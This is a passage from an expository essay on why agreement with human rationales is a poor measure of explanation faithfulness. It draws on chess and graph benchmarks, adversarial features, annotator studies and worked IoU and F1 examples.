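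The mask also depends on whose turn it is, which the twelve grids don't record. It shows the squares controlled by the opponent of the player to move, so the network has no direct way to determine which player's squares should be marked. It can still label the position correctly by checking that neither king is under attack.

A shortcut or a poor explanation method would also produce a mismatch. The checkmate results suggest that the methods are responsible for some of it. In one of Mücke and Pfahler's examples, two pawns are essential to the checkmate because they deny the king its escape squares, yet four gradient-based methods give them low scores. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that these methods may pick up the attacking queen but miss the subtler rules. Feature ablation, applied to the same network, matched the checkmate masks almost perfectly on average, so the network's output usually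 depended on the essential pieces.

Ablation has an advantage here because the checkmate mask is also defined by removing pieces. The mask shows which removals change the correct label, and ablation shows which removals change the network's output. Ablation's result is therefore the best evidence in the study that the network was right for valid reasons. A network that merely reacted to a queen near the king would not respond to the removal of almost exactly the right pieces. Ablation looks much worse than integrated gradients for checkmate when measured by Euclidean distance (10.2 against 2.8), but that measure also depends on the size of the scores. Large scores are far from a mask of ones and zeros even when they highlight the right squares.

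No comparable evidence exists for "no check", but it would be easy to collect. A researcher could move an enemy bishop by one square so that it attacks the king, and see whether the network's output changes to "check". *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests chess engines with edits that should make no difference. In a position without pawns or castling, for example, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the outcome of the game or whether a king is in check, so a network that had learned where on the board checks usually happen could fail such a test. Mücke and Pfahler report accuracy only on held-out positions from the same collection of games.

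### When part of the evidence is enough

Redundant evidence causes mismatches even in benchmarks designed to have a single correct explanation. Many tests of graph neural networks attach a small pattern to a random graph, and the pattern determines the label. In the BA2Motif dataset, the pattern is either a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring of five nodes. The benchmark treats the whole pattern as the correct explanation.

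A house is a five-node ring with one extra link, which divides it into a triangle and a square. *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) reports that nodes have an average of exactly 2 links in the graphs with a ring and 2.08 in those with a house. A connected graph with an average of exactly 2 has as many links as nodes, so it contains only one closed loop. In the ring graphs, this loop is the ring itself, so they can't contain a triangle or a square, and finding either shape is enough to identify a house. A network that detects only triangles will always be right, but a faithful explanation of its answer will highlight three of the house's five nodes, and the benchmark will count the other two as missed.

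*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes redundant evidence as one of several pitfalls in these benchmarks (summarised in Chaszczewicz, 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*). Another pitfall is that a network may have a default answer. For example, it could answer "ring" unless it finds a triangle. The ring would then contribute nothing to the answer, so a faithful explanation would not highlight it. This default is a valid rule for these data. The chess network may have recognised "no check" in a similar way, by not finding an attack.

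An explanation method can also score well without revealing anything about the network. If the pattern's nodes have more links than the others, a method that highlights well-connected nodes will match the pattern. This happens in practice. Chaszczewicz reports that Amara and colleagues compared purpose-built explanation methods with simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by their links alone. The baselines almost always won on the early benchmarks of this type.

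Finally, the network may be too inaccurate to have learned the pattern, or its architecture may force it to process other parts of the graph as well. In either case, the explanation method scores poorly because of something the network did.

Faber and colleagues are also wary of deletion tests such as comprehensiveness, which can miss a pattern the network used if the graph contains a second pattern that is enough to determine the label. To avoid these pitfalls, they built three synthetic datasets called infection, community and saturation. No explanation method did well on all three. The gradient-based methods had mixed results, and two methods designed for graph networks did poorly.

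Comparing explanations with a planted pattern can still be useful. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanation methods on two synthetic datasets and one set of molecules, using both their match to the known patterns and tests similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The two kinds of score correlated strongly, so the patterns seem to have been a reasonable guide to what the networks used on those data. But tests like comprehensiveness have the weakness that Faber and colleagues describe, so both scores could penalise the same faithful explanation when the evidence is redundant.

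### Valid evidence or a shortcut?

The difference between 2 and 2.08 links per node also allows a network to solve BA2Motif just by working out the average number of links, without recognising any shape. Fontanesi and colleagues found that this method works on three of the four synthetic datasets they examined, and that one type of network apparently uses it.

They trained three types of network, all of which reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets. They then scored the explanations with a measure that is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect match. For a network called GESN, two explanation methods scored only 0.70 to 0.81 against the planted patterns on the three datasets. They then wrote a new reference explanation based on the average number of links, which marks the nodes with more than three links because these raise the average most. Against this reference, the scores for GESN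 rose to between 0.99 and 1.00.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores from integrated gradients, one of the two methods, also rose to 1.00 for some networks that had apparently learned the patterns. Fontanesi and colleagues think this method favours well-connected nodes when the nodes carry no other information. The other method, CAM, calculates how much each node adds to the final output. With CAM, the scores rose to 1.00 on all three datasets for GESN but fell on all three for a second network, GIN. The results for the third network were mixed.

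The average number of links per node predicts the label perfectly for any number of new graphs from the same program, but there is reason to doubt that it is valid evidence for a house. Adding a link between two distant nodes in a ring graph raises the average to 2.08 without creating a house. If we attach the ring to a denser random graph, the average will be too high even before we add a link.

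The answer depends on the task. The average is a spurious correlation if the task is to find houses, but it is as good a reason as the house if the task is to sort the graphs that this program generates. For a real task, we could choose between these readings by asking where the model is meant to work, but nobody intends to use a BA2Motif classifier anywhere. Fontanesi and colleagues call the average a second ground truth.

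### Evidence that people don't notice

Annotators can't mark evidence they don't know is there, whereas they could have marked a triangle or the word "but". For example, neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, although eye specialists knew of no visible difference that an annotator could have highlighted.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs are full of valid evidence that nobody annotated. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Ilyas and colleagues claim that the alterations often change patterns that really predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated the resulting mistakes as flaws in the models.

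They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to each input:

E[inf over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

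A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, because small changes can make it point to the wrong class. Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each training image. They altered the image very slightly so that an existing network assigned it to the new class, then changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although it would still look like the same dog to a person. They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

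On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained on the original images got 95.3% right. Networks trained on the altered images with random new labels still got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figures were 96.6% and 87.9%.

A second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that the result came from a small amount of visible evidence for the new label leaking into those images. The researchers relabelled each class as one particular other class, so that every dog became a "cat", for example. A network that learned what dogs look like would call the dogs in the test set cats. The new networks still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet images, so they must have learned a good deal from patterns that people can't see.

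If a model relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation of its decisions will mean little to people. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we can't expect explanations to be both faithful and meaningful to people unless we change how we train models. The faithful explanation would probably score low on a benchmark of human rationales.

Whether these patterns count as valid evidence is less clear. They predict the labels of new photographs, but those photographs came from the same collections as the training images, so the patterns could still be shortcuts present throughout a collection. They also fail the editing test, since a tiny alteration reverses the pattern while the image still shows a dog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions their value, arguing that if they are as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations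 of images from them alone.

Non-robust features may not explain every adversarial example either. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that use them from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such bugs exist, and their training experiment only requires that some predictive patterns are invisible to people.

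Chess provides an example of unfamiliar evidence that people can learn to use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. The program reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human games or labelled moves to learn from, so it had no human reasons to imitate.

The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal description of a position, and searched for the simplest direction that satisfied a set of constraints. They then kept only the concepts that helped another AI system when taught to it and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

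Finally, they turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, the grandmasters got better at finding its moves in other positions based on the same concept. For example, in one position where most players would continue an attack on one side of the board, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other.

The study had only four participants, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. Agreeing with AlphaZero is also not quite the same as playing better, although AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But the concepts also helped a different AI system, which would be unlikely if they were just quirks of one network. According to Schut and colleagues, many of the concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, so an annotator might mark the right pieces without knowing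 why they matter.

### Do more accurate vision models agree less with people?

If the best models find evidence that people miss, more accurate models should agree less with people. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in 84 image classifiers.

Their human data came mainly from ClickMe, a game in which a person uncovers the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object, while a neural network tries to name it. The researchers compared the resulting maps with each classifier's gradients. They reported the correlation as a percentage of 0.66, the correlation between two random halves of the players.

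The classifier that agreed best with people, DenseNet121, reached only 38%. Agreement fell among more accurate classifiers. The most accurate one, ConvNext, classified 85.8% of the images correctly, but its agreement was 22%, about the same as that of a network with 63% accuracy. The researchers also used the average of all the human maps as the same explanation for every photograph. Only half of the classifiers agreed with people better than this average map did, because people tend to choose the middle of the picture.

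Gradients can be a poor guide to what a network uses, so falling agreement might only mean that gradients describe newer networks less well. But another experiment that did not use gradients as explanations found a similar trend. The researchers showed 199 people photographs with only some of the pixels that players had considered important visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether there was an animal. They gave the classifiers the same task. In general, classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy responded less like people as more of the object became visible.

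Fel and colleagues offer two explanations, which they consider equally likely. The best classifiers may have become better than people at this task, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. Agreement scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing the classifiers on edited photographs or photographs from other sources might.

Their attempt to reverse the trend somewhat supports the shortcut explanation. They retrained four networks to match the human maps as well as the labels. In one of them, a vision transformer, agreement with the maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy rose by 4%. If its accuracy had depended on evidence that people ignore, pushing it towards the evidence people use should have lowered that accuracy. However, the new training procedure may account for part of the gain. The researchers found that the procedure alone did not change the accuracy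 of two other networks, but they report no such check for the transformer.

All 84 classifiers date from 2022 or earlier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the finding without extending it to newer models. Fel and colleagues did not retrain CLIP or the other largest models of the time, because it would have cost too much.

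## How complete and consistent are human rationales?

Annotators often leave out valid evidence that they could easily have marked. In the invented film review, "are marvellous together" is enough to justify the label "positive". An annotator could mark those three words and move on without marking "never drags", which most people would also accept as a reason.

### Marking enough and marking everything

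DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale sufficient if it contains enough evidence for the label, and comprehensive if it contains all the evidence. They consider the rationales in four of ERASER's seven datasets more or less comprehensive already. The other three (film reviews, Wikipedia passages and trial reports) have the longest texts, and finding every piece of evidence in them is expensive. Paying medical professionals to do this for the trial reports cost about 13 dollars per report.

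Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), who first collected the film review rationales for *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, also had little reason to ask annotators to highlight all the evidence. They wanted to train classifiers from fewer labelled examples, and a few good highlights can help with that even if others are missing.

When DeYoung and colleagues asked new annotators for all the evidence, the share of the text that they marked was much larger:

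| | Original rationales | All evidence requested |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: share of text marked | 7.45% | 19.10% |
| Film reviews: phrases per review | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| Film reviews: tokens per phrase | 6.6 | 12.8 |
| Trial reports: share of text marked | 1.38% | 4.47% |
| Trial reports: passages per question | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Trial reports: tokens per passage | 40.3 | 35.2 |

The two columns come from different annotators and mostly different texts, so the comparison is rough. In the film reviews, some of the increase comes from longer phrases rather than additional reasons. In the trial reports, almost all of the increase comes from additional passages.

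An incomplete rationale can lower an explanation's agreement score. Suppose the original film review rationales are a subset of the comprehensive ones, and an explanation picks its words at random from the comprehensive rationale. Its precision against the original rationale would be only about 7.45/19.10, or 0.39, even though all of its words are valid evidence.

### Giving a model only the rationale

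Another way to check rationales is to see what a model can do with them. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests to human rationales instead of a method's explanations. Four of its six datasets come from ERASER: the film reviews, the reading comprehension questions (MultiRC), the claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER) and the sentence pairs (e-SNLI). The other two are Wikipedia editors' comments, in which annotators marked personal attacks, and SST, a set of one-sentence extracts from film reviews. Nobody had marked reasons in SST, so Carton and colleagues derived its rationales from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases.

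As in ERASER, the scores depend on how far the model's confidence in its answer drops when it sees only the rationale (sufficiency) or everything except the rationale (comprehensiveness). But Carton and colleagues subtract the sufficiency drop from 1, so higher is better for both scores. They also treat any rise in confidence as a drop of zero, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1.

For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four types of model that Carton and colleagues tested, the comprehensiveness of the human rationales was between 0.3 and 0.5. The highest possible score may be well below 1, because a model that chooses between two labels may give its answer a probability of about 0.5 even with no text. If that probability was 0.95 with the full text, no rationale could score much above 0.45. Carton and colleagues therefore also compared each score with the result for an empty text. After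 this correction, the rationales for the film reviews, SST and the Wikipedia comments were generally less comprehensive than those for the three tasks that compare two texts.

Two of their examples show how annotators' choices can cause low scores. One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The album's title is in the first sentence of the source text, and its release date is in the second. The human rationale leaves out the title, so someone reading only the rationale can't tell what came out in 1997, and sufficiency is 0.005. In the other example, a Wikipedia comment contains two personal attacks and the annotator marked only one. The marked attack was enough for the model, so sufficiency is 1.0. With that attack removed, the unmarked one was still enough, so comprehensiveness is 0.001.

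A low score can also result from a flaw in the model. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" down in the other, and the annotator marked exactly those two words. Sufficiency was still only 0.002, because the model had not learned that the words contradict each other. The scores also kept changing during training after the model's accuracy had settled. They are therefore a poor measure of annotation quality unless someone looks at the examples. Northeastern University's *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* proposes judging human explanations by how much they help or harm a model's performance, but that judgment would also depend on the model.

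Some rationales look better when judged by model accuracy. Carton and colleagues compared RoBERTa's accuracy on full texts with its accuracy on rationales alone, both with and without retraining it on rationales. In four of the six datasets, at least one rationale-only version was more accurate than the full-text version. By this measure, they rate the rationales as strong for FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and the Wikipedia comments.

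To look for redundancy, researchers removed random words from each rationale. A rationale contained several separate reasons if the remaining words still let the model reach its answer and the removed words let it do so without the rest of the rationale. This was the typical pattern in the film reviews, SST and the Wikipedia comments, where an annotator can justify the label with one reason and stop.

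For some labels, the text contains no evidence for annotators to mark. A comment is harmless if it contains no attack, for example, and annotators marked less than 5% of the words in harmless comments on average, compared with 35% in attacks. A model must still have some way of recognising harmless comments, but the annotators' rationales contain almost nothing to compare it with.

### Instructions and workers

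How much people mark also depends on how researchers phrase the request. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) gave crowd workers 100 extracts from SST-2 (the version of SST with only positive and negative labels) and 100 questions from CoS-E, ERASER's commonsense dataset. They chose items with clear, correct labels, told the workers the answer, and asked them to mark the important words.

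Chiang and Lee first varied who could take part. The platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, records how often earlier employers approved a worker's submissions. Among workers with an approval rate above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions had no words marked, even though the instructions said that they would reject such submissions. With a threshold of 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. But some workers in every group marked only the first word or scattered their marks over punctuation and words like "the". A few workers with the platform's "Master" qualification also did consistently poor work.

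CoS-E contains signs of careless work. Its annotators wrote out their reasons as well as highlighting words. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found that 119 of the 1,221 questions in the development set had the same written reason, "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", which seemed valid for only one of them.

In their second experiment, Chiang and Lee hand-picked reliable workers and gave them seven versions of the instructions. The table shows five of these versions and the average share of words workers marked under each. The last two columns show how well two explanation methods for a BERT model agreed with the resulting rationales on SST-2.

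| Workers had to mark | SST-2 | CoS-E | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting the answer | 29% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Words whose removal would make them less confident | 21% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Supporting parts, after examples with few words marked | 36% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Supporting parts, after examples with whole phrases marked | 45% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

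The agreement measure here is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a second annotator marks only "marvellous" and "never drags" in the 15-word film review. The two annotators agree on 13 of the 15 words, a rate of 0.87. Since both leave most words unmarked, we would expect agreement of 0.60 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.67.

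Integrated gradients scored higher than the plain gradient method when workers imagined removing words, and lower when they had seen examples with whole phrases marked. The model and its explanations were the same both times, though the researchers adjusted how many top-scoring words they kept to match how much the workers had marked. The comparison used only 100 extracts and gave no margins of error, so a difference of 0.05 between two methods may be due to chance. The range for integrated gradients across instructions, from 0.34 to 0.47, is less likely to be.

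Asking about removal also produced the best agreement between workers on SST-2, but like the deletion tests, it can miss redundant evidence. A worker who follows the instruction literally could leave out both "marvellous" and "never drags", because the review stays clearly positive if only one of them is removed.

A benchmark's users therefore need to know who the annotators were and what they were asked to do. According to Chiang and Lee's review, none of ERASER's seven datasets comes with both the annotators' qualifications and the detailed instructions they were given.

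### Six groups of annotators

Careful workers with the same instructions can still mark different words. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) compares six groups of annotators, combining two age ranges (below 36 and above 37) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white). The final data contain 7,458 annotations by 744 people, covering SST-2, CoS-E and DynaSent (customer reviews labelled by sentiment). One person from each group annotated each item, first choosing a label and then marking the evidence for it.

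People who choose different labels will mark different words, so Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only on the 522 items where all six annotators had chosen the same label. Even on these items, the token F1 between two groups was only 0.60 to 0.67 on DynaSent, 0.52 to 0.64 on SST-2 and 0.41 to 0.52 on CoS-E. In one CoS-E question, annotators have to say where they would find people "standing in a line outside", and the answer is a bus depot. The researchers point out that one person might choose it because people are standing there and another because the line is outside.

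Averaged over the datasets, the rationales of white annotators were the most similar to those of other groups (0.58), and those of young Black annotators were the least similar (0.54). This difference is small compared with the disagreement between any two groups. Each group had only one annotator per item, so we can't compare people within a group. We therefore don't know how much of the disagreement comes from age or ethnicity and how much would arise between any two people.

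Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the rationales with explanations of 16 language models. On the two sentiment datasets, the explanations generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for white annotators on SST-2. On CoS-E, the groups differed little. With layer-wise relevance propagation, token F1 averaged 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. Recruiting annotators mainly from one group could shift a benchmark's scores by a similar amount, enough to reorder methods with similar scores.

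The study also shows that carefully worded instructions don't ensure that annotators mark a consistent amount of text. For CoS-E, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues used Chiang and Lee's instruction to mark words whose removal would lower confidence. Their annotators marked 33% of the words on average, compared with 20% in Chiang and Lee's study. The two studies used different questions, and Chiang and Lee selected both their workers and their questions more strictly.

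### Reasons for a different answer

Annotators usually justify the gold label, whereas an explanation method usually explains the label the model predicted. If a model classifies the film review as negative because of "slow start" and "drags", a faithful explanation will highlight those three words. Only "drags" is also in the human rationale, so precision is 0.33 and recall is 0.20, even though the explanation may account perfectly for the model's mistake.

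In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) train a system to produce explanations that resemble human rationales, and they acknowledge this problem. Annotators can't know what a model will predict, so their rationales may be misleading training examples when it predicts a label other than the gold one. Chan and colleagues do not consider this serious for their system because they also train it to predict the gold label, which makes its predictions match that label more often. That answer is reasonable for items the model gets right, but it doesn't help with the remaining errors.

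A benchmark can avoid the mismatch by leaving out wrong predictions, a recommendation that DFKI repeats, but then it can't test explanations of mistakes. Chiang and Lee instead applied the explanation methods to the model's score for the gold label, whatever the model had predicted. The human rationale and the explanation then concern the same label, but when the model is wrong, that label isn't the answer it gave.

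The annotator's task also differs from the model's, even when their labels match. An annotator who already knows the label has to find support for it, but doesn't have to weigh negative phrases such as "slow start" against positive words such as "marvellous". Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose their own labels partly because explaining other people's choices is error-prone.

### Expert ratings of bank transactions

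Experts may know about evidence that crowd workers would miss, and researchers can ask them to consider every feature instead of highlighting a few. *SancScreen* (Jakobs, Kotthaus et al., 2022) did this for sanction screening, where financial institutions check payments against international sanctions. Each transaction has 19 features, such as whether the name of a person involved matches an entry in the reference data. Experts rated every feature of 753 transactions on a scale from −3 (strongly suggests stopping the payment) to +3 (strongly suggests letting it through), with 0 for uninformative.

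This format largely prevents annotators from stopping after one reason. It also records whether a feature counts for or against a decision, whereas a highlight would show only that the feature matters. For instance, the experts usually rated a match with a bank in the reference data as either uninformative or a reason to stop the payment. In the explanations of both models, a random forest and a neural network, a match tended to count as a reason to let the payment through.

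The experts rated one feature, the number of internal datasets with information from the transaction, as irrelevant in 96% of cases. Most explanation methods still gave it some weight in many transactions. Jakobs and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes used this feature, which they regard as relying on a spurious correlation. The models might instead have found a useful pattern that the experts had not noticed.

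Integrated gradients and one version of KernelSHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution, were among the closest methods to the experts overall, but among the worst at giving this feature no weight. Both used a baseline of all zeros. Jakobs and colleagues suspect this baseline explains the methods' good overall results, because most features are either 0 or 1.

The experts knew the correct label when they gave their ratings, so the gold-label problem remains. Jakobs and colleagues also report no measure of agreement between experts. ERASER's trial reports lack one too, since DeYoung and colleagues expected medical professionals to agree and had only one annotate each report. Expertise makes a rationale more credible, but neither dataset shows whether a second expert would have given the same one. Outside these benchmarks, *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and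 Dhage, 2026) audits human explanations in educational assessment.

### Where annotators agree

A defender of these benchmarks can reply that people do agree on the evidence in many tasks. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement on six of the seven datasets and describe it as substantial or better in all of them:

| Dataset | Cohen's kappa | Token F1 | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 24 |
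| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9,807 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99 |
| Film reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 96 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 100 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 199 |

For e-SNLI, BoolQ and the film reviews, these figures compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes that annotator, which makes agreement look higher. The film reviews had two annotators, and their average recall against the "majority" was 0.99, so the majority probably consists of the words both marked. Average precision was 0.69, which means that, on average, each annotator left out about 30% of the words the other marked. Comparing the two annotators directly would give a token F1 of roughly 0.69 instead of 0.80.

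Even so, the reply is persuasive for tasks like FEVER, where the evidence is often a sentence that states the relevant fact. Two people who look for it will usually find the same sentence, and anyone who wants to check the claim needs to read it. The reply is less persuasive for CoS-E. DeYoung and colleagues compared their own annotations with the existing ones and got a token F1 of 0.65, but Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found no two groups above 0.52 on the same dataset.

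High agreement also doesn't mean that rationales are complete, because two annotators can leave out the same evidence. The rationale without the album's title, for example, comes from FEVER, the dataset with the highest agreement. DeYoung and colleagues consider FEVER's rationales more or less comprehensive, but Carton and colleagues don't expect them to contain all the relevant text.

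## What does a high or low agreement score show?

Even if annotators had marked every valid piece of evidence in every review and agreed about all of it, an agreement score would still depend on which words the model used and on whether the explanation method reported them faithfully. Real annotations are often incomplete, so a single score combines these two unknowns with a third, how much valid evidence the annotators left unmarked.

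A low agreement score could have several causes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, credits Gilpin and colleagues with the point that an unreasonable-looking explanation may reflect a flaw in the model or in the explanation method. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), nobody can tell which from the explanation alone. It's also possible that the model and the method both worked well and the annotator left out a good reason.

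For the invented film review, we would expect roughly these scores:

| The model used | Method highlights what the model used | Method highlights what people mark, whatever the model used | Method highlights unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked evidence ("never drags") | High | High | Low |
| Valid evidence that nobody marked ("but") | Low | High | Low |
| A shortcut ("film") | Low | High | Low |

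High and low scores can both occur in every row, so neither tells us what the model used.

Benchmark users usually take a high score to mean that the model used the evidence annotators marked and that the explanation method reported this correctly. In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues say it is unclear what high or low overlap with human rationales implies for the things people want from explanations, such as trust and fair decisions. They point out that treating rationales as ground truth assumes that the rationales contain "all and only the patterns relevant for a task".

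### How an unfaithful method can win

In a hypothetical collection of signed reviews, some reviewers like almost everything and others like almost nothing. A model bases a share p of its predictions on the reviewer's name and the rest on the words that express an opinion. Annotators mark exactly those opinion words, so incomplete annotation is not a factor in this example.

A perfectly faithful method highlights the name whenever the model used it. The name shares no words with the human rationale, so IoU is 0. For the other reviews, the method highlights the opinion words and IoU is 1. Its mean IoU is therefore

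p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

A method that highlights the opinion words in every review scores 1 whatever the model does. The method could pick out words like "marvellous" and "dull" from a fixed list, without using the model.

If the model relies on names for 40% of its predictions (p = 0.4), the faithful method scores 0.6, and any method that averages 0.7 regardless of the model outranks it. More generally, a method with a constant average of m ranks higher than the faithful one whenever m is greater than 1 − p. For m = 0.7, that means whenever the model relies on names for more than 30% of its predictions. The ranking is therefore most likely to be wrong when the model relies heavily on a shortcut, which is when people most need a faithful explanation.

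The same problem arises when a developer tries to improve a method. If a change to the faithful method raises its score from 0.6 to 0.7, the new version must be highlighting opinion words in some reviews where the model used the name. These must make up at least a tenth of all reviews, because no review can add more than 1 to the total. The higher score would look like progress even though the method had become less faithful.

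Some explanations that ignore the model get high agreement scores. In the study by Fel and colleagues, a single average map of where people look agreed with people better than the gradients of half the classifiers did. Researchers have also found that the ranking of explanation methods can reverse when models respond to a planted trigger.

### Several phrases that are each enough

Redundant evidence can lower a faithful method's score even when the model uses no shortcuts. Suppose every review contains three phrases of equal length, each enough to determine the label. The model uses one of them at random, and a faithful method highlights only that phrase.

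If annotators stop after marking one phrase, the method has a one in three chance of highlighting the same one. IoU and F1 are both 1 if the phrases match and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of each is 1/3.

If annotators mark all three phrases, the highlighted phrase is always among them, so precision rises to 1. Recall is only 1/3, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/2. IoU is still 1/3, because the explanation and the rationale share one phrase out of three.

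We can compare this with a method that always highlights all three phrases:

| Method | Phrases marked | Precision | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the phrase the model used | One | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Highlights all three phrases | One | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Highlights the phrase the model used | Three | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Highlights all three phrases | Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method that highlights everything never scores lower than the faithful one, although two thirds of what it highlights played no part in the decision. Completing the annotations widens its lead on IoU. F1 and IoU always rank two explanations of a single review in the same order, but their averages over many reviews may rank two methods differently. When annotators mark one phrase, for example, the two methods tie on IoU, but the faithful one scores lower on F1.

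Precision is the most informative of these scores when the annotations are complete. A faithful explanation of valid reasoning then has a precision of 1, so a low value means that the model used a shortcut or that the explanation method is inaccurate. Precision alone doesn't show which, and it can be high even when the method highlights valid evidence that the model didn't use.

### Scoring only correct and confident predictions

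DFKI recommends keeping only correct and confident predictions, which avoids comparing a model's reasons for one label with annotators' reasons for another. But this filter can't rule out shortcuts that lead to the right answer. For example, a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow is correct about every wolf photographed in snow.

The filter can even increase the share of predictions that depend on a shortcut. If the model uses the name for 400 of 1,000 signed reviews, with 95% accuracy, and opinion words for the other 600, with 80% accuracy, it makes 380 correct predictions based on names and 480 based on opinion words. Names then account for 44% of the correct predictions, up from 40% before filtering, so the faithful method's mean IoU falls from 0.60 to 0.56.

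A confidence threshold can make this worse. If the model is confident about all 380 name-based predictions but only half of the 480 opinion-based ones, then 380 of the 620 remaining predictions (61%) are name-based, and the faithful method's score falls to 0.39.

Filtering for correct answers helps if the shortcut is less accurate than the valid evidence. On a new website where the name is right only half the time, 200 of the 680 correct predictions (29%) would depend on the name. However, benchmarks usually use held-out data from the same collection as the training data, where the shortcut still works.

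Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, observed something similar in a real model. They trained BERT on RACE, a reading comprehension dataset in which each item has a document, a question and a list of possible answers. The model got 65.7% of the development items right. They then deleted the questions and ran the trained model again.

Without the question, the model gave the same answer for 68.4% of the items it had originally got right, compared with 55.4% of those it had got wrong. In most of these unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Over all items, 64.0% of the answers stayed the same, so keeping only the correct ones would slightly increase that share. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model had ignored the question, because the document and the options might provide enough evidence on their own. But people normally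 need to know the question before they can answer it, so their reasons may be quite different from the model's.

A newer study suggests that confidence may not be a good filter either. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For 452 of the questions, radiologists had marked the region that showed the finding, so the right answer was always "yes".

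A language model that received only the text of these questions, without the X-rays, got 91.8% of its answers right, so keeping only correct answers would retain most of that model's answers. Among the systems that did use the X-rays, confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the region the radiologists had marked. A confidence threshold would therefore not have identified the answers for which those marks were a good guide to the model's reasons.

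### Why better annotators would not solve the problem

Jacovi and Goldberg's case against human-provided labels applies even if the annotators are perfect. Faithfulness concerns the relation between an explanation and the model, but an agreement score compares the explanation with a human rationale. The model has no influence on that rationale, because the annotator works only from the input and the label.

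Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Faithful explanations of the two should then differ, but the human rationale is the same for both, so it can't be the correct reference for both. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same criticism of all measures that compare explanations with prior knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model.

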